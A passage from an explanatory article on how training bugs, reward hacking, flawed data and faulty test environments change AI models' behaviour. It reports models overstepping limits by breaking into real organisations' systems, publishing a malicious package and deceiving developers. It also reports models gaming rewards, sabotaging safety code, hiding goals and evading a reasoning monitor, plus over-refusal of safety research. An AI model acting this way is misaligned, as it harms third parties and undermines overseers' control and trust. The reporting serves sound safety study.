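If an error affected 0.01% of episodes, the same inspection would find it only about 1% of the time. Redwood suggests an automatic test that could cover far more cases. The test would change only the reasoning in an episode and check whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process for catching such errors in a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' guesses about Anthropic's systems. Redwood also says that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its case that the model was safe,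 and that it probably takes more care over the parts it relies on more.

### Did the exposure change the models?

Exposed reasoning matters only if it affected the reward. In the discussion under Redwood's post, one commenter argued that it couldn't have, because a program that checks whether a spreadsheet is correct doesn't use the model's reasoning. Others replied that a reward model grading the whole attempt might well give it a lower score for an openly stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports the second view, since it says preference models (reward models trained on judgments of quality) received the reasoning in some cases. Anthropic does not know whether this significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

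Later models allow a rough comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that similar errors affected about 0.1% of that model's episodes. One of the commenters gave a figure of 7.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic tested all these models on SHADE-Arena, where a model is told to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a second model that reads its reasoning and actions.

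| Model | Episodes exposed | Reasoning mentions the side task | Side task completed undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | affected | 99% | near 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | affected | 99% | near 0% |
| Mythos Preview | about 8% | 21% | about 3.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 77% | just over 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 0.1% | 93% | just over 1% |

Opus 4.8 mentioned the side task more often than Opus 4.7 did, as one would expect if exposure makes models less open. The other comparisons fit that explanation less well. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were trained with the same error as Mythos Preview, yet they almost always mentioned the side task. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had nearly equal exposure but very different results. The rate of undetected sabotage was about the same in Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.7 had nearly 80 times the exposure.

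Anthropic also measured how well models can control their reasoning on request, for example by not mentioning a particular word. This ability was highest in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and declined over the next two releases, with Opus 4.8 among the lowest of the models tested. A low score is reassuring because such a model would probably be less able to hide a plan. But the models also differ in ability and in much of their training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the error. Isolating it would take two training runs identical except for the exposure.

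Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks that accidental exposure is not the main pressure on Claude's reasoning. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its visible answer. Developers reward and penalise answers, so habits Claude learns there could carry over into its reasoning. Anthropic describes a similar route, noting that Mythos Preview's answers to users sometimes contain text resembling its private reasoning.

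A model can also inherit the effects of an old mistake. Anthropic starts training each new model partly on transcripts from earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones. According to its *Alignment Risk Update*, this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the code prevents new exposure to that incentive but does not remove habits already in the transcripts.

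Even with little or no exposure in training, a chain of thought can leave out important parts of what a model is doing. In a preliminary study of Opus 4.8's activations during training, Anthropic found signs in around 5% of sampled episodes that the model was representing a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one.

### How a narrow flaw can spread

The reversed reward taught GPT-2 the one bad behaviour it rewarded. A flaw can also teach a model things that nobody rewarded, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main chat model at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without saying so. The examples did not mention ethics, politics or AI.

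The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects. An automatic judge rated about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a fairer guide to how far the problem had spread. The later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for some models.

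A control model trained on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code was not the cause of the misalignment. A second control was trained on the same flawed code, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Only the reason for writing the code differed, and this model also stayed aligned.

This suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a trusting user dangerous code. In Marks and colleagues' terms, the flawed examples may have shifted the Assistant towards a more malicious character. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activations that was associated with morally questionable characters and became stronger in misaligned models. Strengthening this pattern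 made a model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

A second explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models to give bad medical advice. They could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by adding a penalty for changes in other areas. The general version fitted the training data better for a given size of weight change, and held up better when the researchers disturbed it. If general changes are easier to learn, training will tend to find them by default. The two explanations are compatible, because a change of character may be a general change of this kind.

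The flaw can also stay hidden. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular marker. It then gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent. Engineers would call this a dormant fault, and the model would have passed a test that did not include the marker.

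Emergent misalignment differs from simply ceasing to refuse harmful requests. The model trained on insecure code still refused most directly harmful requests, and far more of them than a model trained to comply with them. Measuring only how often it complied would therefore have understated the change in its values.

### When models learn to cheat in training

Developers are more likely to accidentally use flawed reinforcement learning tasks than to accidentally train a model on thousands of examples of sabotaged code. A flawed task can let a model earn the reward without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a programming task might give full marks if the model makes the test program exit early and report success.

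In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing several such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to be vulnerable. Once the model had learned to cheat, misaligned behaviour rose sharply on every test, although training hadn't rewarded any of it. When asked to work on the code of an AI safety project, the model tried to sabotage it in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to hide them and appear aligned.

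One remedy, called inoculation prompting, closely resembles Betley and colleagues' control with the security class. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Apparently, cheating is much weaker evidence of a model's character when the model has permission to cheat. Anthropic now uses inoculation prompting as a backup protection.

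Inoculation prompting can interfere with other safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the system that looks for cheating during training reliably detected data from earlier studies of emergent misalignment and caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. It missed one of the others because an inoculation prompt described the behaviour as permissible.

The experiment made cheating easier to learn than usual, since the model had read about the tricks beforehand and practised on tasks chosen for their weaknesses. Anthropic says that small changes to its normal training have not readily produced models with coherent or subtle misalignment. It also cautions that the study used models much less capable than Mythos Preview. But some of the conditions do arise in practice. Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws before use, and it found many in the tasks for Mythos Preview but did not catch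 all of them before training began.

Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions occasionally seemed to cover them up. Anthropic thinks that rewarded cheating and errors in how it built the training tasks may have contributed, but it attributes the behaviour mainly to the model generalising badly from training that did not cover such situations. The case is therefore only a partial example of a training mistake changing a model's behaviour.

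### How easily training can repair the damage

A small amount of further training can sometimes reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour on their tests. Together with the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, where a tiny change to the weights removed refusal, this suggests that small changes can restore good behaviour as well as damage it.

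In Anthropic's reward-hacking study, MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat and gave it standard safety training, based on human preferences in ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have concluded that the training had worked.

The results may differ because Wang and colleagues corrected and tested their models on fairly similar kinds of question, whereas the Anthropic model's agentic tests involved situations that its safety training had not covered. The original flaws also differed, because the Anthropic model had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on many real tasks rather than from a single set of examples. Neither result shows that the underlying tendency has gone when the bad behaviour stops. Together, they show that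 corrective training can take few resources when developers know what has gone wrong, and that developers need to check its effects in settings unlike those used in training.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to make the repair general. It added tasks that penalised behaviour such as exceeding the model's permissions or destroying things to get round an obstacle. In some, the model found that it had already misbehaved and had to admit this and avoid making matters worse. Anthropic made these tasks different from its tests so that good test results would not simply reflect practice. All the severe incidents it observed came from versions that predated some of its most effective changes. This is consistent with a successful repair, but the later versions have also had less time to fail.

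### Missing, leaked and unbalanced data

Correct code can still train a model on the wrong data. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that they were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. According to the model's system card, the company then found it had accidentally left out a dataset meant to teach the model to resist such instructions. The omission left a gap in one part of the model's values rather than teaching it anything bad, and most ordinary conversations would not have revealed the gap.

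The same system card reports that some early versions of Claude Opus 4 responded to certain prompts as if they were the deceptive AI in an experiment that Anthropic and others had published in 2024. The pre-training text included transcripts from that experiment, which the researchers had written to study misaligned behaviour, and the model had learned to imitate that behaviour. Developers now often put a distinctive string of characters in such material so that filters can find and remove it. Anthropic says it uses these strings to keep public alignment tests out of its training data.

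Training can teach a model the wrong behaviour even when each example is sound, if the datasets are poorly balanced. Anthropic found that a recent model was refusing an unusual number of requests to help with AI safety research. It traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets meant to make the model safe as an agent. This imbalance had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Correcting it reduced the refusals without any training on safety research itself. Because the mistake made the model too cautious, measuring only the rate of harmful responses would not have revealed it.

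### When the code works but the signal is wrong

A model can also learn bad behaviour from a training program that contains no bug. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People often like agreement, and the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the formal evaluations and a user trial looked good.

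A milder version of the same problem had appeared in the GPT-2 project. Ziegler and colleagues also trained the model to summarise news articles and posts from Reddit, and told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and raters can check them quickly. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit.

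In both cases the program computed the reward its designers had chosen, so the fault was in the specification. A careful reviewer could have found the reversed sign in GPT-2's training by reading the code, but the code that led to the copying had no error to find. OpenAI's researchers recognised the copying as a problem by reading the summaries themselves and disagreeing with the raters.

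## What do bugs around a deployed model do to its behaviour?

A product built on a model can behave badly even when the model's weights are exactly what its developers intended. Ordinary software carries each message to the model, adds instructions, picks the words of the reply and runs any commands. Bugs in this software usually make the model worse at its work, but some have also changed what it says or does to other people. In the most serious cases so far, the model and its instructions were undamaged, but its test environment had an internet connection that nobody knew about.

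### From a message to a reply

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, a router chooses a server to handle it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude runs on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and that each copy of a model is spread over tens of chips or more.

Other code then assembles the model's input text, which includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools and the new message. This text and the model's training are its only sources of information about who is asking, what it may do and where it is running.

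The model uses this text to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and separate code picks one. Claude's servers use top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and chooses among those at random, favouring the likelier ones. The code then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation.

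An agent's output also includes commands, which other software runs and then returns the results as more text. A command's effect depends on where it runs, so the same command might delete a file on a sealed test machine or on a customer's server.

A bug in the code that picks tokens can undo a refusal. Suppose a model receives a harmful request and gives a probability of 0.97 to a word that begins a refusal, 0.02 to "Sure" and 0.01 to everything else. The model will almost always refuse. If a bug removes the most probable word, "Sure" becomes the most likely opening, and the rest of the reply will tend to follow from it. A hardware fault can cause the same error in a single reply, but a software bug can repeat it on every server that runs the code.

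### Bugs that made Claude worse at its work

The example is invented, but a bug of that kind affected Claude in August 2025, one of three overlapping bugs. Anthropic traces it back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their code sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and so produced different top-ranked tokens. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. That bug was in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some combinations of workload and model. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

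A second bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long conversations. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic balanced its traffic raised that share, to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Conversations that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users were affected more than others.

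The remaining bug was a configuration mistake that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the reply. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some programmers received code with obvious errors.

The postmortem describes lower quality throughout and mentions no change in what Claude refused or permitted, but this does not establish that nothing changed. The company's routine checks include safety evaluations, but the evaluations it ran missed the decline that users were describing, so they could also have missed a small change in refusals.

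In April 2026, Anthropic attributed another decline, this time in Claude Code, to three changes in the surrounding software. The company had lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It had also added a line to the system prompt to make replies shorter, which made the code Claude wrote worse. The third change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

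Users again complained about poor performance rather than bad behaviour. But a model that works from a record of its conversation relies on that record for the limits users have set as well as for facts. If a similar bug deleted a user's instruction to leave certain files alone, the model could change those files simply because it could no longer see the instruction.

### Old instructions in Grok

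Grok's conduct changed in July 2025, when it made antisemitic posts after an update restored obsolete instructions. According to xAI, the old instructions encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said this led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts and to set aside its core values in order to be engaging.

xAI had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose. The Verge reported that, shortly before the incident, the company added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line after the posts appeared.

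The two accounts are compatible, since the old and new instructions pushed in the same direction. Separating their effects would require rerunning the same conversations with each set of instructions alone, and xAI has not published such a test. Under either account, a few sentences in the prompt were enough to cause selective loss, because Grok remained fluent and responsive while permitting things that xAI said it should not. The problem was easy to repair because removing text from a prompt takes minutes, whereas values altered by training need more training to fix.

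### Sealed tests with an open connection

In the cases with the most evidence, the instructions were intact but one statement in them was false. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine in a fictional company and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that models had reached real organisations' systems during such exercises, which came from an outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

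Anthropic followed this in September 2026 with an alignment assessment, which added a fourth incident from January. The four incidents comprise seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours of active work:

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's systems after losing access to its target | Part of the exercise |
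| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | A replica of the internet |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used credentials from a company that installed it | A simulation |

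Fifteen outside systems installed the package that Mythos 5 published. The company thinks all of them belonged to security firms that check new software. The library removed the package within an hour.

None of the prompts said which systems were in bounds. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. In every run, the model kept to the task of finding the hidden information. It did not work with other agents or try to hide what it had done.

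### The first explanation and its revision

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a test. By its account, the models had followed their instructions but wrongly, though arguably reasonably, believed that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. Anthropic did say that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it discussed, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

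Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment, both of which it had seen before in milder versions. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

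The transcript of Mythos 5 shows why the first account was tempting. Early on, the model noted that if the internet it had reached was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was not real. According to the July report, one of its arguments was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which the model took as a sign that somebody had staged the scene. When security firms' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

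A reader who sees only this reasoning could conclude that the model was honestly mistaken. To test that, the researchers changed the evidence.

### What happened when the evidence changed

Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the command results from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. These copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was probably dealing with a real system in only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence when it saw each result separately, but apparently not in the middle of the task.

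The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. A few hundred actions later, about 15% did, although the evidence had kept accumulating. The answers also changed sharply when the surrounding software condensed the long record of the model's work to save space, which is a routine operation. The share of answers acknowledging possible real effects fell to almost zero after the first condensation and rose back to about 40% after the second.

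The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when asked privately, in a note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% normally). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it went back to saying it was certain that nothing was real in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that the target was real at 5%, then called this a lazy hedge when challenged and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

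The most informative experiments reran the model from a chosen point after editing what it had just read. Adding signs of a real system when the model was about to commit to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Adding signs of a simulation did not clearly change its actions either. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet had a strong effect. With that line added, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

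A reminder of the rules worked better the more recent it was. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. It never stopped without a reminder. The researchers call this a momentum effect and suspect that it contributed to the biased reasoning.

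The researchers also used tools that translate the model's activations into words. In 19% of the places where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and the researchers treat the result as weak evidence.

The other two models that they studied closely failed in different ways. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real before deciding that it was a complete replica. It described 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real internet, whereas a separate copy, judging each item alone, put the figure at 66%. Its decision to stop turned out to be less reassuring than it had looked in July. When the researchers reran the model from the moment at which it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the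 time. If each further stretch of ten actions had offered the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within a hundred actions would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 43\%.$$

But the chances may not be independent. A model that has reasoned its way past one warning may dismiss the next the same way, so it might never stop.

After the research model's original target had shut down, the researchers offered the model a command for ending a task that had become impossible and promised no penalty for using it. The model used the command within four turns every time. This suggests that having no way to quit contributed to the harm.

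When asked, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that its target was a real operating company, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to proceed. Its reasons were that it could reach the company from the exercise network and that the names matched. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model had already accepted this. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the system from 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read from the system. A direct message from the operator cut the share to zero.

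### When values depend on a belief

To follow the rule "do not attack real companies", a model has to decide whether the company in front of it is real. If a fault in the environment makes the model decide wrongly, it can cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent, even though its weights and values are unchanged. Most other practical rules, such as "do not use a system without permission", also depend on facts that a model can get wrong in this way. Here, a model's "belief" means a claim about the situation that shows in what the model writes and does.

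A false belief is a complete excuse only if the model was confident for good reasons. Suppose that finishing the task is worth G if the target is simulated, and that the attack does harm H if the target is real. A model that gives probability p to the target being real should go ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,H, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{G}{G+H}.$$

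If the harm would be 99 times as large as the gain, the model should continue only if p is below 1%. The harm of breaking into a stranger's computer is plausibly at least 99 times as large as the gain from finishing a practice exercise. On these assumptions, Mythos 5 should have stopped at its own estimate of 5%, and also at the 1% to 2% it gave when challenged.

The inequality separates several kinds of failure. A model may have a sensible threshold but a wrong p because somebody gave it false information, which is roughly how Anthropic first described the incidents. A model may also have too high a threshold and go ahead despite serious doubt, as Mythos 5 did. Evidence that made it far more likely to voice doubt hardly changed its actions, though near-certainty stopped it. Its caution was backwards, because it seemed to need proof that the target was real before it would stop.

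Biased reasoning is harder to place because it makes one side of the inequality depend on the other. If a model lowers p because training has reinforced a tendency to continue, then a high G produces a low p. The belief looks like an independent reason for acting but is partly a result of the decision to act. Better information may not help much, since the model can explain that away too.

The relevant belief can be about permission rather than about whether the situation is real. For Opus 4.7, p was the probability that it was acting without permission. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning raised ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given it permission and whether that covered a real company's system, it admitted every time that it had none.

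Inoculation prompting permits cheating in a particular training setting. It presumably relies on the model being right about which setting it is in, and Mythos 5 was wrong about that for hours.

### Whether the environment failed or the values did

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the test environment for the four incidents, which all happened in tests from the same partner. It describes them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would probably not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. A search of about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, found no other cases as severe.

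The early version of Opus 4.6 is the best evidence for this view. It accidentally made its target unreachable, realised the task was impossible, and tried to abandon it. A second misconfiguration blocked the command for giving up, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A person in that position would have asked for help, but the model had nobody to ask. Even so, it went on to take credentials and read someone's personal information, and only about 1% of its recorded reasoning mentioned that the systems might belong to an unrelated third party.

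One piece of evidence against this view is that models with different training behaved differently in the same faulty situation. Nine models continued the same text from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so every time. The internet connection alone cannot explain that gap. But the ranking changed with the situation, and Opus 5 almost never held back on the research model's transcript.

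The environment is even less to blame in a separate case. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* entry attributes 17 events to the model, many of which reportedly involved attempts to deceive real developers into accepting malicious code. The institute contained the activity, and nobody identified any resulting harm. How far this case differs from the others also depends on whether the model thought those developers were real people.

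In dependability engineering terms, the best description is probably a dormant fault in the values that a fault in the environment activated. Both faults were necessary for the harm. Sealing the network would have prevented these incidents, but the tendency would have remained and could have caused harm on the next unsealed network. The experiments make it hard to treat the false statement in the prompt as the main cause of the Mythos 5 incident, since the model carried on when the evidence in front of it contradicted that statement.

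According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were a consequence of the misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that outsiders could not check its assurances while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript.

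### Where the habit may have come from

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training and found no single cause. One likely contributor is that much of a model's training takes place in mock websites and applications. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that nothing was real. In one case it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission because it correctly believed the purchase was in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. A model that has nearly always been in simulations may assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure, and then act as if its actions have no real consequences.

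Some of these training tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution, so the model tried other things, such as guessing passwords. These excuses became less common as training went on, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them. They were still more common in Mythos 5 than in most recent models.

A decision about training probably made matters worse. The company had built some tasks that were impossible for a good reason, and rewarded the model only for accepting that they were impossible. It was unsure of the tasks' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, so it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment,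 it continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released one.

### Replications and later evidence

Four incidents are too few to show how common the behaviour is, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time.

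Every harmful run included a statement that something was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer models reached such conclusions less often and were less likely to do harm when they did.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that called the environment fake were also correct, and recognising a badly made simulation is not necessarily a sign of biased reasoning. The improvement is not simply a matter of newer models being better. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs, which makes Mythos 5 look like an outlier. In a related test of whether models would try to leave a sandbox, Claude Sonnet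 4.6 had the highest rate of attempts at 70%, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a larger test called Siren. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes how it gives models routine jobs in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. The models have no permission to leave in any of the more than 1,700 scenarios. In the most worrying outcome, a model uses what lies outside in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and four newer models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. Mythos 5.1 had never tried to leave its sandbox in the earlier replication, which is a reason not to rely on any single test.

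Siren also complicates the role of beliefs. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four newer models mentioned the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The newer models thus suspected a test more often but misbehaved less, whereas in the replication harm always came with a claim that something was fake. Suspicion can evidently affect behaviour either way, since a model may reason that nobody can get hurt or that somebody is watching. The researchers do not know whether suspicion explains the newer models' restraint or whether training produced both. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports that, according to Oscar O'Rahilly, who worked on Siren, other experiments suggest Claude may respect limits better when it believes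 a situation is real. If so, test results could overstate the danger in some settings, but a model that wrongly decides it is being tested could still do real damage.

Describing the sandbox and stating six rules in the system prompt reduced models' attempts to leave the sandbox by 68% to 96%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of about 2% or less for the recent models. Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of cases, according to Clubic. Accurate information about the situation therefore helps most with models that already tend to respect limits.

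Other cases of models acting on real systems have come to light since the September assessment. In one case, during automated testing, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly forbid filling in forms. Anthropic rated the newly reported cases as less severe than the earlier ones. It has also raised its official estimate of the risk from misalignment, citing the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the estimate to reflect uncertainty and thinks its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low".

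Nearly all the detailed evidence about the four hacking incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it concerned the use of AI in research and was separate from that investigation.

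## How much can a small error in an explicit goal change?

The models in these incidents got their values from training. Theorists have long studied another kind of system, which pursues a goal that somebody has written down. The goal is usually a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and the system picks the action with the highest expected score. Chess programs, unlike chatbots, work roughly like this.

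An error in an explicit goal can be small in the text of the formula, as when a programmer forgets a term or types a minus sign by mistake. It can also be small in its effect on the scores, so that no outcome scores much more or less than it should. Errors that change the scores only slightly usually do limited harm, but a small error in the text can change the scores enormously.

### Leaving out one value

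Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI alignment, made the best-known argument for this danger in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has reliably inherited human values in detail. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom, our dislike of repetition, might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not whether the feeling was about anything real, might fill the future with illusions. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

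The argument relies on several premises, including that no short formula captures what people value. *Complexity of value* distinguishes this premise from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, however pointless. If good values were simple to write down, the orthogonality thesis would not make it hard to build a system with good values.

Yudkowsky also assumes that intelligence would not give a system a value it lacks. A capable system would explore its options for as long as exploring was useful, then keep repeating the best one it had found. It could know that people hate repetition and still have no reason to avoid it. He further assumes that nothing would restore the value later, because no remaining system would want to.

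How much a missing value matters depends on how values combine. Suppose that there are ten of them, and that a system divides one unit of resources among them, giving value $i$ a share $x_i$. Here are two invented formulas for the total worth of the result:

$$V_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sqrt{x_i}, \qquad V_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{10}x_i$$

Suppose a system divides its resources among ten values, and total worth is either the sum of the square roots of the shares or the product of the shares. Both are highest when each value gets a tenth. If the system's goal leaves out one value, that value gets nothing and the others get a ninth each. The sum then falls from 3.16 to 3.00, a loss of 5%, while the product falls to zero. Boredom plausibly works more like the product, since endless repetition could spoil even a wonderful experience. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one value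 works this way.

### Replies to the fragility argument

*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once somebody has fully spelled them out, and that the fragile step is defining them. Suppose that U is the correct utility function, but a system maximises U + W, where W is an unwanted term that varies by at most one unit. Let x\* be the best outcome according to U, and x′ the outcome that the system chooses. Since the system chose x′,

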